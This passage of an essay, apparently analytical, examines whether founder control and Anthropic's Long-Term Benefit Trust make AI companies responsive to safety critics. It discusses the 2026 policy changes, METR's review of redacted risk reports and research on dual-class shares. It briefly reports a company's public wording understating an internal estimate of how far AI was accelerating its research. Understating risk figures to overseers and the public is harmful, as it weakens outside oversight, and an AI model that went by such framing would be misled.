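Those figures are weak support for founder control. The most promising companies can insist on special voting rights because investors want their shares anyway, so they might have done well under any voting rules. Three years is too short to test the main objection, that a good leader may become a bad one and stay in charge. Share prices also don't measure whether a company has been careful with a dangerous technology.

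*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) predicts that the listing will put the structure under increasing pressure. Shareholders can push down the stock price, which makes it harder to raise money and reduces the value of employees' shares. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Missing the target would not affect a trustee's own finances. But an employee with both Anthropic stock and a Class E vote might lose money from a pause, and the founders could appeal to that financial interest.

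### Whether critics can reach the trustees

A critic who wants to change Anthropic's course through the trust has to persuade three trustees, which is a majority whether the trust has four members or five. The trustees are public figures with reputations to protect, and they would lose no money by agreeing with the critic. The critic does not need to own stock or show that caution would be profitable. No comparable group has authority over the founder at Meta or SpaceX.

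However, the trustees can ignore the critic. They choose one another, and nobody outside Anthropic helps select them. They don't have to hold hearings, answer letters or explain why they declined to act.

Critics also cannot easily take the trustees to court. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, the trust is not a charity, so no attorney general supervises it. Under the 2023 terms, the company and certain groups of long-standing shareholders could enforce the trust. They might well sue trustees who damaged the business for no good reason, but they would have much less reason to sue trustees who let it do whatever it liked, which is the failure safety critics fear most. The law therefore does almost nothing to discourage trustees from being too lenient, though it gives them some reason not to be too strict.

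The trust's one regular public statement is a commentary at the end of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress on faith. A yearly commentary lets critics compare the trustees' opinions with the company's conduct. But the company produces the report, and the trustees would show more independence if they published their own account of what they had asked the board to change.

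Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who can say no when the company's mission and its commercial interests conflict. The trustees can, if the directors they have appointed are willing to act and the trustees themselves are prepared to fight the founders. The trustees have not yet shown publicly that they would remove a director.

Trustees with no financial stake are more open to persuasion than founders or investors, but they answer to hardly anyone if they are not persuaded. They are less independent in a confrontation, because they could lose their powers if they sided with a critic against the founders and the employees disagreed. A critic would be wise to make the same case to Anthropic's staff, who can leak, protest or resign like employees elsewhere, and who now also have votes that might preserve the trust's powers.

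## How Anthropic answered its safety critics in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic mostly responded to safety critics by defending its decisions or publishing more information, rather than by changing the decisions. New information can help critics make a better case next time, but only a changed decision affects which models the company builds and releases. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have pressed it to change its decisions, but very little is publicly known about what they did.

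### Dropping the promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains.

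Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic will not commit to following alone. The company argues that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

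Anthropic retained two promises to delay highly capable models. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will hold its own back until it has a strong safety argument. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument and Anthropic cannot yet match them. Neither promise covers a close race with a competitor that lacks a strong safety argument, which is probably the case that worries critics most.

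Anthropic (2026) said the new version kept what had worked and made the company's decisions more transparent. It promised regular risk reports, for example, and said it would work towards having outsiders review them. Semafor reported that a board member defended responding flexibly rather than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", and that an executive saw no sense in making unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

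Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments further. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" and had always paid too little attention to the harm current chatbots do.

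A promise to pause is only useful if the company keeps it when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before it had to pause. That criticism applies even if, as Anthropic's defenders can argue, it is better to withdraw a promise openly than to break it later under pressure.

The board probably approved the change. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose amendments, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the trust. Anthropic says its governance commitments are similar to those in the previous version, so the same rule probably applied in February. If so, the trustees could have objected to the change but not blocked it. There is no public record of whether anyone consulted them or what they advised.

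Version 3.0 also gave the trustees a veto when the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer want to go ahead largely because other companies' models are dangerous anyway. The board and the trust must then both approve the risk report. Normally the two officers approve the report themselves and then send it to the board and the trust. By November the Responsible Scaling Officer was Sam McCandlish, so both approvals came from co-founders who share the founders' vote.

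The veto may no longer exist in that form. Anthropic issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May and another in July, and its August risk report has a section on changes to how the company governs and reviews such reports.

### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model was unusually good at hacking. It gave the model to selected organisations to help them secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The trustees reportedly encouraged the limited release.

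This is the only one of the year's four main episodes in which Anthropic is known to have restricted a product. It seems to have acted on its own assessment of the model, not in response to a public campaign. If the executives already favoured a limited release, the trustees' encouragement shows only that the two groups agreed. The encouragement may still have helped the executives justify giving up sales.

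The research group Epoch AI concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the risk was at least partly real. It found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Anthropic (2026) reports that defenders have used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software.

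Anthropic also gave up fairly little by restricting the model. A company that far ahead loses less by waiting than one with a close rival, and news that a model is too dangerous to sell advertises its abilities. On 9 June, about two months later, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

### How fast AI was speeding up Anthropic's research

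Anthropic's policy also covers the danger that AI will speed up its own development until people can no longer keep track of it. Under the July version, Anthropic reaches a threshold when it observes AI helping to double the pace of progress, or expects it to.

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, relying mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, found in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. In May METR (2026) published that review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the same lines. METR seems to have persuaded Anthropic to disclose more, though there is no sign that the company changed its plans for any model.

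The dispute over the next report, in August, overlapped with Anthropic's preparations to sell shares.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August | METR's access to Anthropic's internal data and staff begins |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes its risk report, putting the acceleration below a factor of two |
| 26 October | Anthropic's first public filing for the share sale warns that it may notice a large acceleration only afterwards |
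| 29 October | METR's access ends |
| 2 November | An amended filing adds that this has already happened, and that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its findings |
| 10 November | A second amendment states that Anthropic has met the threshold |

In August Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said that exceeding two overall was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. At that rate, a year of research would produce about 11 days less than the two years of progress that the threshold requires.

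Anthropic's public statement may have been literally true, but "about two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

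Most of METR's team also concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is rough, and a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They thought AI accounted for around 80% of the increase. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the redacted evidence.

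Anthropic had already warned on 2 November that it might soon reach the threshold, so METR's report probably did not force the admission that came five days after it. METR may still have influenced the warning in private, because Anthropic had the right to redact the report and so must have seen a draft before publication.

The share sale gave Anthropic another reason to be frank, because buyers can sue over serious misstatements in registration documents. Its lawyers would have had an obvious reason to worry about a safety threshold that the company expected to reach within weeks. Anthropic attributed the change to its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. On 9 November it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's research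 as a whole. The public evidence does not show how much each reason mattered.

McCandlish replied publicly that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that Anthropic's redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could speed up other laboratories. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

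Anthropic had been more relaxed about a review that METR published in October on a different part of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. But they had worked only from the internal risk report and had far less to reveal.

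METR's access was unusual even with the redactions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits Anthropic for allowing the investigation and would accept the redactions in exchange for it, but also wants Congress to see the full report.

Reaching the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Under its policy, the company plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans more security research and more thorough tests of its models' behaviour. On 10 November it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied. It did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected. In September, Dario Amodei had called on the whole industry to slow down, but Mowshowitz reads the company's October filing as a refusal to do so alone.

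The trustees may have known more in August than the public did. Under the February rules, Anthropic had to send them the risk report, and it shared the unredacted version with regular staff. If those rules still applied, the trustees could have read that a factor above two was plausible while the public read that the company had not reached two. They could also have declared the public version too heavily redacted, which under the February rules triggers an outside review if the report covers a highly capable model. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust could request an external review but had not done so. No public record shows whether the trustees objected to the wording.

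### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

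The signatories disagree about much else. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the law professors Laurence Tribe and Lawrence Lessig. The heads of several groups that want to pause AI development signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up. Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, counted about 430 signatures by the following evening, and the organisers reported more than 1,000 by 24 November.

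A few of the signatories have links to xAI, a competitor. Igor Babuschkin co-founded it, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has advised it. These links can't explain why several hundred other people signed.

*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports three charges from the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the statement. The first is that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while advertising it to investors as a core advantage. This charge is largely fair. According to Mowshowitz, the October filing shows that Anthropic's main business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

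The second charge is that Anthropic weakened its policy in February. It did, but the word "quietly" in the statement is wrong, because the company announced the change and published the new text. The third charge, about lobbying, is less clear because the two documents describe it differently. According to the announcement, Anthropic tried to weaken safety bills, while according to the statement, it sought regulation that serves its own interests.

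Anthropic had already responded to the first two charges in February, when it argued against stopping alone. The signatories would presumably answer that every company in the race can make the same argument.

The statement had no visible effect on the share sale. On 17 November, Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, with an option for the banks to buy 15% more (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Investors bought about 19% more shares than the plan and the option combined, at $83 each, $5 above the top of the range. The sale raised $93.5 billion, compared with the roughly $70 billion that the planned shares, including the option, would have raised at the middle of the range.

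These figures do not prove that investors read the statement and rejected it. Companies usually set the price the evening before trading starts, after big investors have placed their orders, so most buyers had at most a few hours to consider it. Demand might also have been even higher without the statement. But the signatories asked people to give up an investment they expected to profit from, and offered no financial reason to do so. The trustees' view of the statement is not publicly known.

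### Did the trust make a difference?

There is no public evidence that the trust overruled Anthropic's management in any of these episodes. The reported encouragement in April comes closest to showing influence, but the trustees and management apparently wanted the same thing then.

The trustees may have done more in private. OpenAI's safety committee delayed two models, but outsiders know this only because its chair testified about it in court, and Anthropic's trustees have not had to give a similar account. Executives may also drop a plan before it reaches the trustees because they expect an objection. If so, the trust would be working well, but outsiders would find it hard to tell from an ineffective one.

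Anthropic's conduct can be explained without the trust. Its leaders say they take catastrophic risk seriously, which is consistent with the decision to hold back Mythos Preview and with giving METR access that let outsiders find fault with the company's own report. They also dropped the promise to pause, but their stated reason was that pausing alone would make the world less safe, not that the danger had passed.

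Employees may also have influenced how Anthropic answered its critics. The company depends on researchers who care about safety, and it promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, raised such concerns publicly in September. Fortune (2026) reported that he was resigning because he thought the two companies cared more about beating each other than about safety. But the public learned of the difference in wording from METR, even though Anthropic's rules gave staff access to the unredacted August report.

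The evidence for customers' influence is weaker. Businesses that use Claude have an interest in Anthropic not releasing dangerous hacking tools carelessly, and the organisations in Project Glasswing benefited directly from early access. But they had little reason to care exactly how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating.

METR had no votes at Anthropic, but it got more from the company than the statement's signatories did. It had internal figures and could point to a specific sentence that gave readers the wrong impression. Anthropic chose to grant that access, though, and decided how much of the evidence METR could publish.

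## Does founder control make companies less responsive to critics?

Nobody can observe how Zuckerberg would have treated child safety campaigners if Meta's other shareholders had been able to dismiss him. Research on other companies is a partial substitute, because many listed companies have a controlling founder and many more do not. Founder control spread after Google's 2004 listing showed that investors would accept it, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024). Some theorists think founders use control to finish valuable projects that impatient investors would stop, while others worry that founders use it to please themselves at other people's expense.

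### Control as protection for a vision

*Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (Goshen and Hamdani, 2016) argues that founders want control so that they can pursue their "idiosyncratic vision" in their own way. This vision is a strategy that the founder sincerely believes will earn more than the market return, and if it succeeds, all shareholders gain in proportion to their stakes. But a business idea takes years to work, and investors in a struggling company often can't tell whether the founder is incompetent, lazy or just unlucky. They want the power to dismiss him in case he is the problem, while he wants to deny them that power because he thinks he is right and can't prove it yet.

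The investors who controlled Henry Ford's first car company wanted to start selling at once, but Ford insisted on perfecting the design, and they eventually shut the company down. He had the same quarrel with the investors at his second company, and they replaced him. He insisted on keeping control of his third, the Ford Motor Company, which became enormously successful.

Ford's quarrel has a parallel in AI because he was the one who wanted to delay the product. An AI founder who believes that extra testing will prove worthwhile would also benefit from control. But the story does not show that Ford was right to wait. The investors who replaced him at the second company put his car into production as the Cadillac, and that company succeeded too, as Goshen and Hamdani acknowledge.

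Goshen and Hamdani's theory also covers only some safety spending. A founder who delays a model because he expects customers to prefer a safer one has a vision in their sense. They distinguish a vision from benefits that only the founder enjoys, such as pride or fame. If he delays the model to protect the public and expects shareholders to lose money, the delay is not part of a vision, and it doesn't fit well among those private benefits either.

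A safety researcher outside the company is in a similar position to an investor who doubts the founder, but usually knows even less about what is happening inside. A founder who has succeeded by ignoring doubters may ignore the researcher too. His control protects him equally from mistaken criticism and correct warnings.

*Controlling Shareholders and Sustainable Corporate Governance* applies similar reasoning to climate change. It argues that large institutional investors cannot commit to low-carbon innovation, which is uncertain and unprofitable in the short term, and should therefore support controlling shareholders who can. AI safety research is also uncertain and often unprofitable at first. In both cases, the argument holds only if the controller wants to do the research.

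### How a small stake changes the founder's choice

Bebchuk and Kastiel, who criticised SpaceX's governance in 2026, made a more general case against permanent control in earlier work. *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (2019) points out that a controller with a small stake gets all of the personal benefit from a decision but bears only a small part of the resulting loss to the company.

Their reasoning leads to a simple rule for safety spending. Suppose that delaying a model for more tests would cost a company *D*, after subtracting the fines and lawsuits it can expect to avoid. The founder owns a fraction *s* of the company, and nobody can dismiss him. Let *v* be the amount of his own money he would give up in order to be careful, whether out of conscience or to avoid disgrace. He delays the model if:

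*v* > *sD*

In an invented example, delaying a model's release would cost a company $600 million, and its founder is willing to lose up to $30 million for the sake of caution. If he owns 13.4% of the company, which is Zuckerberg's stake in Meta, the delay costs him about $80 million, so he releases the model. If he owns 2%, it costs him $12 million, so he waits.

A founder with the opposite preference would be just as free to act on it. Suppose skipping the tests would cost the company $600 million in expected lawsuits, and he would pay $30 million to launch before a rival. If he owns 13.4% of the company, his share of the loss is about $80 million, so he runs the tests. If he owns 2%, his share is $12 million, so he skips them. A small stake therefore makes the company's conduct depend more on the founder's personal preferences, whether good or bad.

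A hired chief executive often owns even less, but he can lose his job. If he values the job at *J*, and delaying the model raises his chance of dismissal by *p*, he delays only if:

*v* > *sD* + *pJ*

If the people who can dismiss a chief executive want speed, he has a reason to rush that a controlling founder does not have. If they would dismiss him for recklessness, delaying makes his job safer, and founder control removes that reason to be careful. Which case applies depends on the shareholders, and most of Meta's outside shareholders voted against the AI proposals in May 2026.

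The rule also suggests that financial pressure on a controlling founder weakens as his stake shrinks, so critics would have to rely more on persuading or embarrassing him. A $1 billion fine costs a founder with 13.4% of the company $134 million, but a founder with 2% only $20 million. Anthropic's seven founders will together own about 2% of the company if they keep their promises to give away most of their stock. But founders often care about their company's success far more than their share of the profits would suggest, and a large fine would still hurt the company.

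In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), Bebchuk and Kastiel argue that the case for founder control weakens with time, because a founder's knowledge of the market becomes outdated and their stake tends to shrink as they sell shares. Knowledge of AI safety may become outdated too. A founder who understands the dangers of today's models may be badly wrong about those of 2040 but will still have voting control.

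Whoever takes control from a founder may not be more cautious. *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) warns that a founder may expose a company to excessive risk to pursue a costly personal vision. It also warns that hedge funds have strong incentives to take high risks, since their managers earn much of their income from a share of the returns.

### Do extra votes go with worse conduct?

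*Re-Thinking The Hostility Towards Dual-Class Share Structures* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) says that leaders with extra votes can use their freedom to put social and environmental goals first. It also says that none of the most notorious corporate scandals happened at a company with dual-class shares. This is too generous, because two well-known scandals of the early 2000s, at the cable company Adelphia and the newspaper group Hollinger International, involved controllers with extra votes. One of the paper's own examples, Arthur Andersen, was an accounting partnership with no listed shares.

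*Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2009) compared American dual-class companies by how far insiders' voting power exceeded their economic stake. Where the gap was wider, chief executives received higher pay and managers more often made acquisitions that reduced shareholder value. Investors also valued each dollar of the company's cash less, presumably because they expected managers to waste some of it. These results support Bebchuk and Kastiel's view of how controllers treat shareholders, but they don't show how controllers treat the public.

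To study how responsive companies are to critics, researchers usually use measures of corporate social responsibility, which cover matters such as a company's treatment of workers, communities and the environment. *CSR Performance* (2020) explains that dual-class companies are a useful test because their managers are insulated from outside shareholders and might also be insulated from society. Their scores could therefore show what companies do when outsiders have little power over them.

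Two studies appear to give conflicting answers. *Excess insider control and corporate social responsibility* (Hettler, Forst and colleagues, 2021) examined dual-class companies in the United States and found that the more insiders' control exceeded their economic interest, the worse companies' social performance was, mainly in how they treated employees and communities. *CSR performance of dual-class firms in different life cycle stages* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared dual-class companies with single-class ones, using American data from 1991 to 2018. It found that young dual-class companies put fewer resources into social responsibility than their single-class peers, but that mature ones performed better.

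The two results can both be true. Hettler and colleagues measured the gap between control and ownership, while Zhang and colleagues looked at whether a company had shares with extra votes and how mature it was. Even among mature companies that do well on average, those with the widest gaps may do worst.

The finding about mature companies is harder to reconcile with Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument that founder control gets worse with age. One possible explanation is that some badly run dual-class companies fail, sell themselves or give up the extra votes, and so drop out of the mature group. The companies that remain could look better than their single-class peers even if control improved none of them. If the pattern is real, it would suggest that xAI, founded in 2023, is at a worse stage than Meta, though neither company is typical of the American stock market.

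Scores for social responsibility are also an unreliable measure of conduct. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared environmental, social and governance ratings from six agencies and found an average correlation of 0.54, whereas credit ratings from different agencies agree almost perfectly. A study might therefore reach a different conclusion if it used another agency's scores. Some scores also reward a company for having a policy, whether or not the company follows it.

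### Whom an insulated leader listens to

Wages are easier to measure than social responsibility. *Do Entrenched Managers Pay Their Workers More?* (Cronqvist, Heyman and colleagues, 2009) matched listed Swedish companies with records of individual workers' pay and found that chief executives with more control paid their workers more. The effect was weaker when the chief executives also had a larger economic stake. This fits the rule about small stakes, because a chief executive with a small stake who pays generously is mostly spending other people's money.

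The extra pay went especially to employees near the chief executive in the hierarchy, those who worked near headquarters and members of unions inclined to conflict. Cronqvist and colleagues concluded that these leaders were buying easier wage negotiations and better relations with the people around them. So insulated leaders did respond to pressure, but mainly from people who could make their working lives unpleasant.

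The Swedish result seems to contradict Hettler and colleagues, who found that companies with more excess control treated employees worse. Sweden has much stronger unions than the United States, which may explain part of the difference. The studies also measured different things, and a company can pay well but still score badly on workplace safety or its handling of layoffs. For AI companies, the Swedish result suggests that a controlling founder may listen more to the company's own researchers than to outside campaigners. Google's response to its employees over Project Maven is consistent with this.

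Outsiders may do better if they can reach the controller directly. *Why and when owners affect firms' corporate social responsibility performance*, an article from the Chinese business school CEIBS, reports that social initiatives are more likely to advance when those affected deal directly with the ultimate controlling owner. Attention from financial analysts also influences how far owners promote these initiatives. If one person can decide, a critic has to persuade only that person, but nobody else at the company can help if that person refuses.

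*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (Brayden King, 2008) examines boycotts of large American companies between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to give in when a boycott received a lot of media attention, and when their sales or reputation had already been falling. Neither condition depends on critics owning shares. This fits the episodes at Meta and xAI, where publicity and official pressure achieved what shareholder votes could not.

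But a criticized company can also try to look better without changing its conduct. *Keeping Up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) examined 221 boycotts and found that companies announced good works to defend their image, particularly when a boycott attracted more media attention. If rating agencies count such announcements, criticism can improve a company's score while the conduct that provoked it continues. These boycott studies don't show whether a founder with a majority of the votes gives in less often than a hired chief executive facing the same publicity.

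### The latest safety grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most detailed recent comparison of safety practices at AI companies. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. Each company's overall score is the average of its six area grades, on the American scale where an A is 4 points and an F is 0.

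The table includes Google DeepMind because it belongs to Alphabet, whose founders hold a majority of the votes.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
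| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

At first sight, the grades support the idea that founder control is bad for safety. OpenAI and Anthropic scored about 1.5 points higher on average than Meta and xAI. When the institute collected its evidence, OpenAI had its charity, and Anthropic had its trust but not yet the founders' share.

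Part of that match is built in, because one indicator measures whether a company's legal form and governance include enforceable commitments to put safety ahead of profit, which favours a charity or a trust over an ordinary company. Converting the letter grades back into points and averaging them without the governance and accountability area changes no company's average by more than 0.1 points and leaves the order the same. The built-in part is therefore too small to explain the pattern.

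Reviewers also learn little from the indicator about who has control. Their only evidence on Meta's structure was the words "For-profit company", with no mention of Zuckerberg's votes. The entry on Anthropic had not changed since the summer of 2025.

A company can get a low grade for disclosing little as well as for poor safety practice. The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on public information and a survey of the companies, and it concedes that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor safety work. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta answered the 2026 survey, but xAI did not, for the first time since the Index began. This probably lowered xAI's grade, but refusing to answer an outside assessor is also a small piece of evidence about how the company treats critics.

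How a company has treated people who complained is better evidence of how it responds to criticism than its whistleblowing policy, because the two can differ. The institute rated the quality of each company's policy out of ten, and Meta's 4.7 was not far below Anthropic's 5.7 or OpenAI's 5.4, while xAI got 1.0. But reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other cases. They also thought OpenAI's record fell short of its policy.

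The reviewers have their own views. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose documents OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed in 2025. The institute does not publish individual reviewers' grades, so outsiders cannot check whether this affected hers, although OpenAI still came second.

### Grades can move while control stays the same

The Future of Life Institute publishes the Index partly to put reputational pressure on companies, so their reactions to it are a small test of responsiveness. In December 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that Meta and xAI were among the companies with some of the worst possible grades for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI more capable than people. Seven months later, both still had an F in that area. But Meta had risen from sixth to fourth overall, while xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh, according to Axios' *AI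 companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

Zuckerberg controlled Meta and Musk controlled xAI throughout this period, so their voting power cannot explain why Meta improved and xAI got worse. Meta had published a fuller safety framework as American and European legal deadlines approached, and reviewers noticed a change of attitude after it reorganised its leadership. xAI had the missing survey and the scandal over Grok's sexualised images. The institute had also added indicators on safety incidents and military use since the previous edition, which may account for some of xAI's fall.

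Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models become too dangerous, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A charity, a trust and two sets of controlling founders all failed to prevent this, so competition between the companies is a more plausible cause than anything in their charters.

### Why the match with ownership proves little

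Four companies are far too few to separate the effect of ownership from that of other differences between them. If the grades were ordered at random, the two companies without a controlling founder would have a one-in-six chance of ranking first and second. Including Google lowers that chance to one in ten but also weakens the pattern, because Google DeepMind scored only 0.27 points below OpenAI and 1.36 points above xAI. Grades therefore differed much more among companies with controlling founders than between Google and the nearest company without one.

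Anthropic's founders have since acquired a majority of the general vote, although its trust still elects most of the board. If the next edition repeats these grades, the highest-graded and lowest-graded of these companies will both have founders who can outvote the other shareholders.

A more basic problem is that founders choose their company's structure. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, set up a company with a stated mission of safety and then gave trustees the right to elect most of its directors. People worried enough about AI to do that would probably have spent more on safety under any structure. The difference in grades therefore combines the effect of the structure with the effect of the beliefs that led founders to choose it, and comparing grades cannot separate the two.

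Musk's history shows that a company's legal structure and its founder's stated beliefs can both be poor guides to its conduct. He helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit, and xAI was once a benefit corporation. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI still described itself in court as a benefit corporation a year after giving up that status. A structure that the founder can drop whenever he likes hardly constrains him. Musk also personally supported SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, yet reviewers saw no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

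The companies also make money in different ways. Meta's mark for current harms reflects its record on children's safety, including the New Mexico verdict, and a company that sold AI only to businesses would have had few chances to do such harm. Decisions about releasing models matter too. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, behaved worst as autonomous agents in new tests. Meta released its Llama models in this form for years, and it might have done the same under a hired chief executive who saw a commercial advantage in it.

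Formal control may be the wrong thing to compare. *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (2023) argues that some chief executives have great power over their boards because people think they are uniquely valuable, whatever their formal influence over the choice of directors. Altman, for example, had no special votes, so a study that classified companies only by voting rights would have counted him as exposed, but he returned to OpenAI in 2023.

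### Comparing each company with itself

Comparing one company before and after an ownership change avoids some of these problems, because the founder and most of the business stay the same. The ownership changes of 2026 allow several such comparisons.

xAI's parent, SpaceX, began trading on 12 June 2026, nine days after the institute stopped collecting evidence. The latest Index is therefore a convenient baseline for xAI before the listing. Since Musk kept his control, a comparison would test whether public accounts, a share price and a greater risk of lawsuits can make a controlling founder more responsive. Researchers could check whether xAI answers the next survey and how soon it publishes safety reports for new models, compared with the six weeks it took for Grok 4. They could also time how long it takes to correct Grok after a complaint.

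If xAI improved after June, that alone would not show that the listing was the cause. SpaceX had bought xAI only four months earlier, and the rules have been changing for everyone. For example, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Researchers would have to check whether xAI improved more than Meta or Google over the same months. If xAI did not improve at all, they still could not tell whether Musk's voting power or his priorities were responsible.

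Anthropic's founders' share and stock market listing both arrived in November 2026, the month the company announced that it had reached its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Comparing its conduct in October and December would therefore combine the effects of all three. In principle, xAI could help separate the effect of the founders' share from that of the listing, by subtracting the change in xAI's conduct after listing from the change in Anthropic's. But this assumes that listing affects both companies equally, which is doubtful because SpaceX's shareholders cannot sue as a class and most of them probably bought the stock for its rockets and satellites. OpenAI's planned listing in 2027 would add a company that goes public with no founder in control of the vote.

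Shareholder votes may be better evidence than safety grades of how founder control affects Anthropic's response to critics. The founders' share of the vote makes a difference only when other shareholders would have won without it, and the method used for Meta's 2026 meeting can identify those cases. If the founders defeat a proposal for more caution that most Class A votes cast by other shareholders supported, their control has made Anthropic less responsive to safety critics. It has kept the company more cautious if the defeated proposal was for faster releases. Years may pass before either happens, and the founders' ability to win could discourage shareholders from making such proposals.

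Meta could provide a test of Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument about small stakes. If the Delaware court allows the Class C plan, Zuckerberg could eventually halve his economic stake without losing any votes, so only his share of costs such as fines and lost revenue would change. If Bebchuk and Kastiel are right, those costs should influence him less as he sells, and his personal priorities should influence Meta more. But the sales could take eight years, and AI and its regulation will have changed a great deal by then.

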